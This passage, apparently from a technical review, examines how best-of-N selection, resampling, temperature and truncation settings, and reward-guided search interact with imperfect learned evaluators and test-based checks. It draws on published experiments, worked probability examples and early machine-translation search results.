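They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, using models that included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere Command families. Weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. These errors limit the accuracy a model can reach through resampling, because further attempts don't change the share of passing programs that are correct. If 85% of a weak model's passing programs are correct and a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, no number of attempts will let the weak model match the strong one's accuracy.

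Stroebl and colleagues looked for the best number of attempts, K, on HumanEval by trying every value up to 200. They gave a correct program a reward of 1, a false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and a task with no passing program a score of 0. When false positives carried a penalty, the best K was often below ten, even if computation was free. When the penalty exceeded the reward for a correct program, the best K could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the weak model.

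The reason is easiest to see in a formula. On one task, let t be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, f the probability that it is wrong and passes, and c the cost of a false positive. The expected reward from up to K attempts is

(1 − (1 − t − f)^K) · (t − cf)/(t + f).

The first factor, the chance of finding any passing program, always grows with K, while the second doesn't depend on K. More attempts on a single task therefore either always help or always hurt. The average reward can peak when it covers both kinds of task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with t = 0.5 and f = 0.01, and half are hard, with t = 0.001 and f = 0.02. With c = 1, the average reward is 0.24 at one attempt, peaks at 0.42 at five and falls to 0.03 at 200. By the fifth attempt the system has solved nearly all the easy tasks, and further attempts mostly add false positives on the hard ones. With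 c = 0, the average reward for the same programs keeps rising and reaches 0.51 at 200 attempts.

These curves bend downwards for a different reason from those of best-of-N. A resampling system keeps the first program that passes, so it never replaces a correct program with a wrong one that scores higher. Its accuracy levels off, and the decline appears only when a wrong program counts as worse than none, which is the realistic assumption for code that nobody will check before running it. The extended tests are also imperfect, and any errors they miss would make the true false positive rates higher than those reported.

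### Accuracy that keeps rising

A more recent evaluator's results improved over the whole range of candidate numbers its developers tested. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) trained a Prefix Utility Model, which scores the beginning of a solution by how much it helps in finishing the solution. Six small language models attempt a problem with and without the given beginning, eight times each, and the difference in their success rates is the "gain" of that beginning. A beginning with no errors can have no gain if it doesn't lead toward a solution.

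Zhou and colleagues started with 20,000 solutions from seven generators, sampled at temperature 1.0 without truncation. None of these generators produced the test candidates. The researchers built 280,000 pairs of prefixes from the solutions and trained a scorer on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. To use the scorer for best-of-N, they treated each finished solution as a very long prefix.

The experiments used pools of 1 to 128 candidates from four models (three from the Qwen family and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8. The problems came from three sets, the hardest of which was AIME 2025, an American math competition. The new evaluator was the best or nearly the best of the methods compared, and its lead was most visible in large pools. Majority voting often stopped improving where the correct answer wasn't the most common one. Results on AIME were noisier because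 it has few problems.

They also applied the evaluator to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a stronger model than any that had helped to build it. Accuracy again rose with N and was highest in the large pools. This shows that an evaluator can rank another model's answers usefully in pools much larger than a handful. Accuracy could still fall in still larger pools, since Cobbe and colleagues would have seen only improvement if they had stopped at 128 candidates.

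Besides the accuracy of the top-ranked answer, they recorded the ranks of the highest-placed wrong answer and the lowest-placed correct one. These ranks help show whether the rise is likely to continue, because an evaluator that places even its highest-ranked wrong answers well down the list has some margin before a wrong answer in a larger pool reaches the top. The new evaluator did better than its competitors on both measures.

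The competitors included three process reward models with the same architecture and underlying language model. Their clearest declines came when they guided a beam search. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, an evaluator trained to judge whether each step is correct scored 44.0% with 8 candidates per stage and 23.0% with 100. Over the same range, the prefix evaluator rose from 60.0% to 73.6%. These figures reflect both selection and search, but the two evaluators had the same generator and budget.

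### When voting overtakes the evaluator

An evaluator can choose better answers as the number of candidates, N, grows and still do worse than choosing the most common answer, if that method improves faster. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) compared the two methods in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward model learns from experts' worked solutions, without human labels for individual steps. It is trained to distinguish solutions that reach the expert's answer from those that don't and from expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors. They trained three versions, which score only the end of a solution ("sparse"), every fifteenth token ("interval") or every token ("dense").

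Models fine-tuned on the expert solutions generated the candidates at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.95, with N between 2 and 16. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the cases. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with up to ten options per question.

| N | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B: voting | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B: reward, three versions | MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B: voting | MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B: sparse reward |
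|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.3 | +5.4 to +6.4 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| 3 | +7.5 | +6.4 to +9.4 | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| 5 | +10.9 | +6.8 to +10.2 | +6.0 | +2.0 |
| 8 | +13.0 | +8.7 to +11.0 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| 16 | +15.6 | +8.3 to +11.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |

With two candidates, voting barely helps because two different answers tie. With five or more, it beats every version of the reward on GSM8K with this model. On MMLU-Pro, the sparse reward does worse each time the number of candidates increases and ends slightly below a random choice, while voting on the same candidates gains 7.6 points.

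The experiment covered 18 combinations of model, benchmark and reward version. The reward beat voting in all 18 at N = 2 and in five at N = 16. One of those five was the sparse reward for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, which gained 10.3 points, compared with 8.7 for voting.

Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, so a single overrated solution can decide the result in a large pool. It would hardly affect a majority vote, which depends on how often each answer occurs. The generator limits how accurate voting can be. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer, and the rest are spread over many wrong ones. Voting will then almost always be right in a large pool. If only 30% are right and 40% agree on the same mistake, voting will almost always be wrong, so it too can get less accurate as N grows. In their review of earlier work, Stroebl and colleagues list harm on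 hard tasks among voting's known limitations, along with its need for answers that can be counted, which rules out essays.

Adding up the scores of all the candidates that share a final answer uses both the evaluator's scores and the agreement among candidates. In the experiments of Fanconi and colleagues, this weighted vote beat plain voting in 15 of the 18 combinations at N = 16. Cobbe and colleagues had tried a related method, in which only the candidates their verifier ranked highest could vote. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about thirty with 3,200. Both results suggest that an evaluator's scores contain useful information that is ignored when only the top-scoring candidate is used.

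### Unfamiliar answers or an imperfect scorer?

A curve that flattens or falls doesn't show whether the evaluator failed because the answers were unlike its training data or would have made the same mistakes on familiar ones. Unfamiliar answers can't explain some of the results. People wrote the unit tests that Stroebl and colleagues used, and the tests were not trained on sampled programs, so a change of sampler can't explain their errors. Majority voting has no training sampler either, and it levelled off in the experiments of Brown and colleagues just as the reward model did. These results show only the effect of an imperfect selector.

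The two oldest studies kept the generator fixed. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on solutions from the same model that later wrote the candidates, and Gao and colleagues labelled pairs of answers from the same language model whose output the proxy later ranked. The declines therefore didn't require a new generator. They are consistent with the explanation that a larger pool is more likely to include answers too rare to have influenced training. But neither study established that the overrated answers were of a kind missing from the training data. A proxy can also overrate answers with a flaw that was common in its training data, if the flaw is hard to detect.

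Huang and colleagues applied ready-made reward models to several generators, so the candidates surely differed from the training answers in some respects. But they didn't compare each reward model's errors on the candidates with its errors on the training answers, and OASST may simply evaluate arithmetic poorly. Zhou and colleagues tested their prefix evaluator with a different generator, a lower temperature and a stricter truncation rule than in training, and its results still improved up to N = 128, possibly because its training data were broader than the test data, with seven generators and no truncation. They didn't train a version on narrower data to check.

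Fanconi and colleagues come closest to separating the explanations. They also used each reward model to rank answers from the policy it had been trained alongside, which should be the most familiar candidates. The sparse Llama reward that did badly on MMLU-Pro did no better on these answers. With 16 candidates, it lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on its own policy's answers and by 0.2 points on those of the separately fine-tuned model. Both changes are smaller than the margin of error, but they give no sign that more familiar candidates would have improved its results.

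A second comparison supports the same conclusion. On GSM8K answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an interval reward trained with the same base model added 8.3 points at N = 16, while one trained with Llama3.1-8B added 12.1 points on answers from the same source. The evaluator whose base model differed from the sampler's did better, but this may just be because the Llama-based evaluator is better at judging arithmetic.

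## What happens when the temperature or the truncation rule changes?

A new temperature or truncation rule changes the probability of each answer, even with the same model and prompt, whereas drawing more candidates does not. By the change-of-measure bound, the evaluator's average error can grow by a factor of up to the largest density ratio between the new sampler and the old one. That ratio depends on which setting the developer changes and in which direction.

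### How the settings act on the probabilities

If the model gives token i the logit z_i, the token's probability at temperature τ is

p_τ(i) = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ).

At temperature τ, the probability of token i is p(i)^(1/τ) divided by the sum of p(j)^(1/τ) over all tokens j, where p(i) is the probability at temperature 1. Temperature therefore raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/τ. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is 10 times as likely at temperature 2 and 10,000 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At any temperature above zero, the tokens keep the same order of probability, and every token has a positive probability. At temperature zero, the system always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has only one possible answer.

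Truncation rules set the probability of some tokens to zero and scale up the rest so that they sum to 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

Adding truncation is much safer than removing it. Suppose the training sampler didn't truncate and the test sampler uses top-p at 0.95. The surviving tokens had at least 95% of the probability before truncation, so none of them becomes more than 1/0.95 times as likely. For a 200-token answer, the density ratio is at most (1/0.95)^200, or about 28,500, which is large but finite. An ordering guarantee for the training sampler also still holds, because the test sampler can't produce any answer that the training sampler couldn't. If truncation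 is used in training and removed later, some answers that had zero probability now have a positive one. Their density ratio is infinite, so the training error no longer limits the test error.

This can happen even if the truncation setting stays the same. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, point out that three common programs for running language models (Hugging Face's, vLLM and SGLang) apply temperature before truncation, while Llama.cpp does the reverse by default. When temperature comes first and flattens the probabilities, top-p needs many more tokens to reach its threshold. The table gives the median number of tokens each rule kept per step while ten models wrote long texts.

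| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 1 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Top-nσ, a newer rule, keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, which scales those distances and the standard deviation equally, so the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature. The set of tokens that min-p keeps grows slowly as temperature rises. With its fraction set to 0.1, min-p at temperature τ keeps any token that was at least 0.1^τ times as probable as the top token at temperature 1, so the effective fraction at temperature 2 is 0.01. If the software truncates before applying temperature, each of these rules keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

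### The three answers at other temperatures

The earlier example has three one-token answers, a, b and c, with qualities 0.5, 0.8 and 0. The evaluator scores a and b correctly but gives c the top score of 1. The table shows the answers' probabilities after applying the temperature formula, without truncation.

| Temperature | a | b | c | Quality of one draw | Chance that 16 draws include c | Quality of best-of-16 |
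|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.846 | 0.154 | 0.000002 | 0.546 | 0.003% | 0.779 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.589 | 1.6% | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.591 | 0.386 | 0.022 | 0.605 | 30.3% | 0.557 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 slightly improves the generator. The average quality of a single draw rises because b gains more probability than c, and a pool of 16 is even more likely to contain b. A perfect evaluator would pick b from nearly every pool at either temperature. This evaluator picks c whenever c appears, so the expected quality of the selected answer falls from 0.786 to 0.557, which is worse than a single draw. A developer who checked only the average quality, or only whether the pool contained a good answer, would have preferred temperature 2.

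The best selection size also changes, from 63 draws at temperature 0.5 to 14 at temperature 1 and four at temperature 2, where the expected quality never exceeds 0.694.

Top-p at 0.99 removes c at temperature 1, because a and b together have 99.9% of the probability. Best-of-16 then has an expected quality of 0.799. At temperature 2, if the software applies temperature before truncation, a and b together have only 97.8%, so the same rule keeps c. If an evaluator was trained with this truncation at temperature 1, moving to temperature 2 would raise the probability of c from zero to 0.022. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would exclude c at both temperatures and include it only at temperatures above about 2.85.

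### How the changes multiply

Combining the earlier limits for the selection size and for a new sampler gives

E_{q_N}[e] ≤ N · E_q[e] ≤ N · M · E_p[e],

where M is the largest density ratio between the test sampler q and the training sampler p, q_N is the distribution of the answers that best-of-N returns, and e is the squared error of the score. At temperature 2, c is 22.3 times as likely as at temperature 1, and no other answer has a larger ratio. With 16 draws and a training error of 0.001, the bound is 16 × 22.3 × 0.001, or about 0.357. The actual error is 0.303, the chance of returning c. A developer who stayed at temperature 1 would need about 361 draws to run the same risk.

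Raising the temperature τ above 1 can increase a token's probability from p to at most p^(1/τ), so at temperature 2 a one-in-a-million token can become at most a one-in-a-thousand token. This limit is somewhat reassuring for a single token but not for a long answer, because the changes compound across tokens.

Suppose that at certain positions in an answer, the model at temperature 1 chooses a common token with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. At temperature 2 these probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, so the rare token is 2.5 times as likely. An answer that needs five rare tokens becomes 2.5^5, or about 98, times as likely if its other tokens are nearly certain at both temperatures. If it also has the common token at fifteen similar positions, each of these multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.9, and the answer becomes only about six times as likely.

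But there are many such answers, and an evaluator's mistakes usually apply to a kind of answer rather than one exact text. With twenty of these positions, the chance that an answer has at least five rare tokens rises from 4% at temperature 1 to 59% at temperature 2. Answers of this kind would then go from a small part of the training data to most of the pool.

The ratios are much smaller when the evaluator is trained at temperature 2 and used at temperature 1. For the three answers, the largest is 0.7/0.591, or about 1.18. A hundred training draws would include c about 90% of the time at temperature 2, but only about 10% of the time at temperature 1. So, other things being equal, training at the higher of two temperatures and testing at the lower gives a stronger guarantee than the reverse.

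### When the generator gets worse

A high temperature can reduce best-of-N accuracy even if the evaluator ranks just as well, because the model may write fewer good answers. Roush and colleagues tested coding agents, which are language models that fix real software issues by running commands and editing files. They counted an issue as resolved only if the project's own tests passed. At temperature 1, the truncation rule hardly mattered, and the agents resolved 33% to 37% of 100 issues. At temperature 2, agents based on the model Qwen3.5-9B resolved 51 issues with top-nσ but none with top-p or top-k, because their commands became garbled within a few turns under those two rules. No learned evaluator chose between candidates in this experiment, so these failures came entirely from the generator.

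Accuracy can start to drop at temperatures well below 2. On LiveCodeBench, Roush and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B solved 61% to 64% of problems under every truncation rule at temperatures up to 1. At 1.3, its score fell to 51% with top-p at 0.95 but stayed at 63% with min-p.

*DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), an older study, got its best results at temperatures that ruined these agents' performance. It drew 50 programs per task from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, with top-p at 0.95 and temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. It selected a program by running the candidates and comparing their outputs, with and without discarding those that failed a few trial tests. Selection worked best at temperatures between 1.6 and 1.8 on two sets of basic programming tasks, and between 1.2 and 1.4 on LiveCodeBench.

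Output length probably explains much of the difference. If each token has a 0.5% chance of containing a fatal error, about 61% of 100-token programs avoid one, but almost no 10,000-token sessions do. Also, only one of the 50 programs has to be good, and running them is a fairly reliable way to find it, whereas each agent had a single attempt. The two studies also used different models, which may account for some of the difference.

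Checking can also make up for a weaker generator. *Prefix-Denoising Consistency* (2026) tests its verification method on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order.

When the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, two baselines that generate complete answers without the method lost an average of 4.58 and 2.07 percentage points in accuracy over 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy with the method rose from 65.35% to 66.16%.

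### Why a lower temperature can also hurt

Lowering the temperature makes c less likely to appear among the three-answer evaluator's candidates, but it also makes b rarer. With four draws, the expected quality is 0.647 at temperature 0.5 and 0.725 at temperature 1. At temperature zero the model always answers a, so the quality is 0.5 however many candidates the developer draws.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this effect question by question. They tested four models on coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. For nearly every question, the chance of a correct answer had a single peak. If the model was right at temperature zero, its success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. If it was wrong, the rate started at 0%,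 rose to a peak and then fell. Resampling such a question at temperature zero repeats the same mistake, but a little randomness is sometimes enough to avoid it.

*Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) reports the same problem with ChatGPT. At low temperatures, ChatGPT failed systematically even on coding tasks that looked fairly simple. At temperatures of 1.2 and 2.0, it produced plausible code at least once for the largest number of tasks, but succeeded less often on the easier ones.

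The best temperature for a whole benchmark therefore tends to rise with the number of samples. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), for example, the best temperature for a model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why. If the checker never errs, raising the success rate per sample raises the chance of solving a problem however many samples are drawn, so the best temperature for a single problem doesn't depend on the number of samples. But with many samples the easy problems are already solved, so the total can improve only on the hard ones, which tend to favour the flatter distributions that higher temperatures produce.

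Orly and colleagues also computed the best way to spread a fixed number of samples over several temperatures. For at least some sample sizes, this beat any fixed temperature by about 10%, but most of that advantage disappeared when they tuned a single temperature to the number of samples.

All these coverage results assume that someone can recognise a correct answer once it appears. A flawed evaluator can reverse the advice to raise the temperature along with N. Among the three temperatures in the example, 2 is best for one or two draws, 1 is best for three to 17, and 0.5 is best for 18 or more. Even at a low temperature, a large pool already contains b, so more randomness mainly adds c. A developer who follows the advice increases both N and M in the combined bound.

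### Evaluators tested at several temperatures

In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained separate verifiers on answers that Llama 3.1 8B sampled at temperatures 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1, then tested each verifier at all five. The verifiers use decision trees to estimate the probability that an answer is correct from the model's internal activations as it writes the answer. They measured AUC, the probability that a verifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

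On GSM8K, AUC rose with both the training temperature and the test temperature. The harder MATH problems showed a similar pattern, except that training temperatures above 0.6 brought no further gain. On simple linear equations, most AUC values were close together, and the verifiers did slightly better on answers sampled at lower temperatures.

The benefit of training at a higher temperature is consistent with the asymmetry in the density ratios. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest a related reason, that higher temperatures give more varied examples and more questions with both right and wrong answers. Having more data may also have helped, because they drew eight answers per question at every nonzero temperature but only one at zero.

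The rise with test temperature is more surprising, since answers sampled at high temperatures should be less familiar to a verifier trained on low-temperature answers. Piotrowski and colleagues think errors made at high temperatures are easier to detect. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that best-of-N is safer at high temperatures, because AUC averages over ordinary pairs while best-of-N depends on the very top of the ranking.

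A hypothetical example shows how raising the temperature can improve an evaluator's AUC while making best-of-N more likely to return a deceptive answer, meaning a wrong answer that the evaluator scores above every correct one. Suppose that at a low temperature, 50% of answers are correct, 49.9% contain ordinary errors and 0.1% are deceptive. At a higher temperature, 40% are correct, 20% contain ordinary errors, 1% are deceptive and 39% are gibberish, which the evaluator always ranks last. At both temperatures, the evaluator ranks correct answers above ordinary errors 80% of the time. AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.92 because gibberish is easy to rank. But with 100 candidates, the chance that best-of-N returns a deceptive answer rises from 10% to 63%, because it does so whenever the pool contains one.

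AUC also compares answers to different questions, so a verifier can get a high AUC partly by giving lower scores to answers to hard questions. That doesn't help it choose among answers to the same question.

For their selection experiments, Piotrowski and colleagues trained the verifier on outputs sampled at a mix of temperatures from 0 to 1, then drew up to 16 candidates at temperature 1. Best-of-N still fell behind majority voting at the larger pool sizes. Like Cobbe and colleagues, they suspect the cause is wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. Including the test temperature in the training data evidently did not prevent this.

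In an earlier experiment that measured selection directly, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, trained a ranker to predict, without running a program, whether it is correct and what kind of error it contains. They sampled the training programs from the code model Codex, at temperature 0.8 by default. They then used the ranker to select from 100 programs per task on two other benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2. The last column, calculated from their results, shows what share of the gap between random and perfect selection the ranker closed.

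| Benchmark and temperature | Random choice | Ranker's choice | Pool contains a correct program | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 0.8 | 26.3% | 32.3% | 88.4% | 10% |
| HumanEval, 0.2 | 35.2% | 42.7% | 69.5% | 22% |
| MBPP, 0.8 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 84.8% | 11% |
| MBPP, 0.2 | 47.2% | 46.8% | 70.0% | −2% |

On both benchmarks, the lower temperature gave the better final result, even though far fewer pools contained a correct program. This was mostly because the generator's average program was better. The ranker itself did better at 0.2 on HumanEval and slightly worse than chance on MBPP. Inala and colleagues explain the MBPP result by the narrow gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, which leaves little room for a learned ranker to help. That can't be the whole explanation, since the gap also narrowed on HumanEval. But the loss on MBPP is only two of 500 test problems,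 so it is weak evidence that changing the temperature harmed the ranking.

In *CarBoN*, Tang, Chen and Cavallaro (2025) used one fixed process reward model to select solutions to mathematics problems at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6, and found that 0.8 gave the best results overall. We can't tell from final accuracy alone whether the other temperatures did worse because the generator produced fewer correct solutions or because the reward model ranked the solutions less accurately.

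In experiments by Li and colleagues, a learned scorer did badly on the same kind of candidates for which selection by running programs worked well. On an extended version of HumanEval at temperature 1.6, a randomly chosen program was correct 30.2% of the time. Selection with CodeScore, a network trained to predict whether programs run correctly, also reached 30.2%, while filtering by trial tests reached 59.7%. Taking the most probable token at each step gave 39.0%, better than sampling 50 candidates and selecting with CodeScore. The comparison used only one temperature per benchmark, so CodeScore may have been equally unhelpful at lower temperatures.

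Some rerankers need no training, so changing the temperature can't create a mismatch with their training data. In *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) scored each program by how many words it shared with the others in the pool, and in some versions they also used the model's token probabilities. On MBPP, the order of the methods they compared stayed largely the same until the temperature reached about 1. Such methods still depend on the pool, because agreement between candidates is a less reliable sign of correctness when most of them are wrong in different ways.

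*Mind the Gap* (2024) examines how much models improve by checking their own answers. The improvement on GSM8K was smaller at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1, probably because the answers were less varied. The experiment changed the temperature for both generating and checking answers, so it can't separate the two effects.

Agreement among the candidates is also a poor guide to how much a learned evaluator will help. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) tries to forecast the gain from selection using statistics about the candidates' answers, such as how often they agree. An early version made its largest errors on certain fine-tuned models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Few of these models' answers agreed, but the reward model could still pick out a rare correct one. Whether it does so depends on its scores, which statistics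 about the answers alone don't include.

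## What happens when search replaces independent sampling?

Changing the temperature affects which answers the model writes, but the evaluator still scores only finished answers. In guided search, the evaluator also scores unfinished answers, and the system uses those scores to choose which ones the model continues.

### How guided search works

The search treats a solution as a series of steps, each usually a line or paragraph of reasoning. The first few steps of a solution form a prefix. A process reward model scores each prefix, often by estimating how likely it is to lead to a correct answer.

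In greedy search, the simplest version, the model writes N possible first steps and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The model then writes N possible second steps that continue from it, and so on until the solution ends.

Beam search keeps several prefixes instead of one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with two settings, N and M. The model writes N first steps, the system keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and the model writes M continuations of each, which makes N prefixes again. This repeats until the solutions are complete, and the system then selects one. With M = 1 the system discards nothing before the final selection, so the procedure is best-of-N, and with M = N it keeps only one prefix each round, which is greedy search.

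### How far search can move from the training candidates

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes solution y without any search. If y has H steps, then

p(y) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(s_H | s₁, …, s_{H−1}).

Greedy search can keep a step only if it is among the N options drawn at that point. As with best-of-N, the probability of drawing it is at most N times the step's ordinary probability. This limit applies at each of the H steps, so the search returns y with probability at most N^H · p(y).

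A search that chooses among four options at each of five steps can make a solution at most 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely. Best-of-4 also generates twenty steps, but it can make a solution at most four times as likely. Independent sampling would need 1,024 complete solutions to reach the same limit as the search.

The change-of-measure identity implies that the mean squared error on the returned solutions is at most N^H times the mean squared error on ordinary samples. If the error on ordinary samples is 0.001, the bound is 0.004 for best-of-4 and slightly over 1 for the search. The bound for the search gives no information when scores and true quality lie between 0 and 1, because the squared error can't exceed 1 anyway.

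A solution comes near the limit only if its steps are rare and the evaluator ranks each of them first. If every step of a five-step solution has probability 0.1 and always gets the top score, greedy search with four options at each step returns the solution with probability (1 − 0.9⁴)⁵, or about 0.48%, which is 481 times its probability under ordinary sampling.

Beam search has a similar limit. The first round contains, on average, N · p(s₁) copies of s₁, the first step of y. Each later round multiplies the expected number of copies by at most M times the probability of the next step. Over H steps, beam search can therefore make y at most N · M^(H−1) times as likely as it is under the sampler. With N = 16, M = 4 and H = 5, this limit is 4,096, compared with 16 for best-of-16.

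The exponent matters most for solutions that combine several rare steps. Suppose that 1% of the steps a model writes have a flaw that the evaluator rewards, and that every solution has ten steps. Best-of-4 and greedy search with four options per step both draw 40 steps, so each has a 33% chance of drawing at least one flawed step. But the chance that any of the four independent solutions has three or more flawed steps is only about 0.05%. Greedy search picks a flawed step whenever one is available, and ends up with three or more about 0.6% of the time, 13 times as often. An evaluator trained on ordinary samples would have had very few such solutions in its training data.

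### Early cases in machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced this problem long before process reward models existed. In the early 2000s, many systems scored a translation by a weighted sum of features. The features could be log-probabilities or any other function of the source sentence and its translation, such as a word count (Bertoldi, Haddow and Fouet, 2009, *Improved Minimum Error Rate Training in Moses*). Och (2003) introduced the standard method for choosing the weights in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*.

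The method starts with a decoder, the program that searches for high-scoring translations. For each sentence, the decoder lists its highest-scoring outputs under the current weights, and the method looks for new weights that put more accurate translations at the top of these lists. But with the new weights, the decoder finds translations that were not on the lists, and some may be bad. For example, if every listed translation is about the right length, nothing in the lists prevents the tuning from rewarding brevity, and the next search may return fragments. The method therefore decodes again, merges the new outputs into the old lists and repeats the tuning, typically for six to eight rounds.

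Neural translation systems later replaced the weighted sum with the translation model's own probability for a sentence. Beam search looks for the most probable translation, and a wider beam keeps more prefixes. In almost all of the eight language pairs that Koehn and Knowles tested in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), quality fell once the beam exceeded some width, even though a wider beam should help. That width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the translation moved most of the best widths to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell beyond them. The main cause was that wider beams produced shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the effect its name.

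In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched until they had found the model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could safely abandon a prefix once its probability fell below that of the most probable complete translation found so far. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares the output's wording with a human translation.

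| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty one. This can happen even if the model almost never produces an empty translation when sampling. An empty translation with a probability of one in ten thousand is still more probable than a good 30-word translation whose words have a typical probability of 0.7, since 0.7³⁰ is about one in 44,000. Good translations may have nearly all the probability in total, but it is spread over many different wordings.

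The scorer here was the translation model itself, so these results don't involve a mismatch between a training sampler and a test sampler. They show that a score can work well with a weak search and fail with a strong one. A separate evaluator might not prefer short answers, but it can have other biases that appear only with a stronger search.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found such biases in COMET, a separate neural network that rates translations. COMET's ratings agree well with human judgements of existing systems, but they used it to choose outputs. They sampled many translations and selected the one that COMET rated highest on average when it treated the other samples as reference translations. Their results for English and German showed that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers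 and names. Training it on additional synthetic examples did not fully remove the problem. Selecting among complete samples is a milder form of optimisation than guided search, but it was enough to expose the weakness.

### Search against a process reward model

Snell and colleagues compared guided search with best-of-N on 500 problems from MATH, using Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. They first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a public data set in which people had labelled the individual steps of GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-N easily exploited the reward model's errors, which they suspected was because PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's.

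They then trained a process reward model for PaLM 2 without human labels. To estimate the value of a step, they had the generator complete the solution several times from that point and checked how often it succeeded. Both the source of the solutions and the labelling method changed, so we can't tell from the improvement which one had caused the earlier problem.

The search experiments used this second evaluator, with up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. The evaluator had been fitted to PaLM 2, which also generated these solutions, so search could exploit the evaluator's errors even without a change of generator.

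Results differed greatly between easy and hard problems, which the average does not show. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five levels according to how often PaLM 2 solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search did worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest level no method achieved much. They think the evaluator is mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies its errors. On harder problems the generator seldom finds a correct answer unaided, so the evaluator's guidance can help more than it harms. Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched or beat best-of-N with up to a quarter of the computation.

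They also tried lookahead search, in which the model writes up to k further steps before the evaluator scores a prefix. For the same amount of compute, this generally did worst. They attribute the result partly to over-optimisation, since lookahead is the most powerful search they tried. But each candidate also took k + 1 times as much compute, so a fixed budget allowed fewer candidates.

### Depth and width

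*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how errors accumulate over many steps. It calls a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. Greedy search fails if, at any step, a prefix that isn't viable outscores all those that are. If the risk of this is 5% per step, the search keeps a viable prefix through 20 steps only 36% of the time.

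Drawing more options per step has the same benefit and danger as drawing more candidates in best-of-N. Keeping w prefixes instead of one reduces the danger, because the search then loses every viable prefix only if at least w bad ones outscore them all at the same step. Joo and Klabjan assume that the evaluator's random errors are independent and normally distributed. Their definition of "viable" also covers almost any prefix, since a model could notice a mistake and start again. The analysis is more realistic if "viable" means reasonably likely to succeed.

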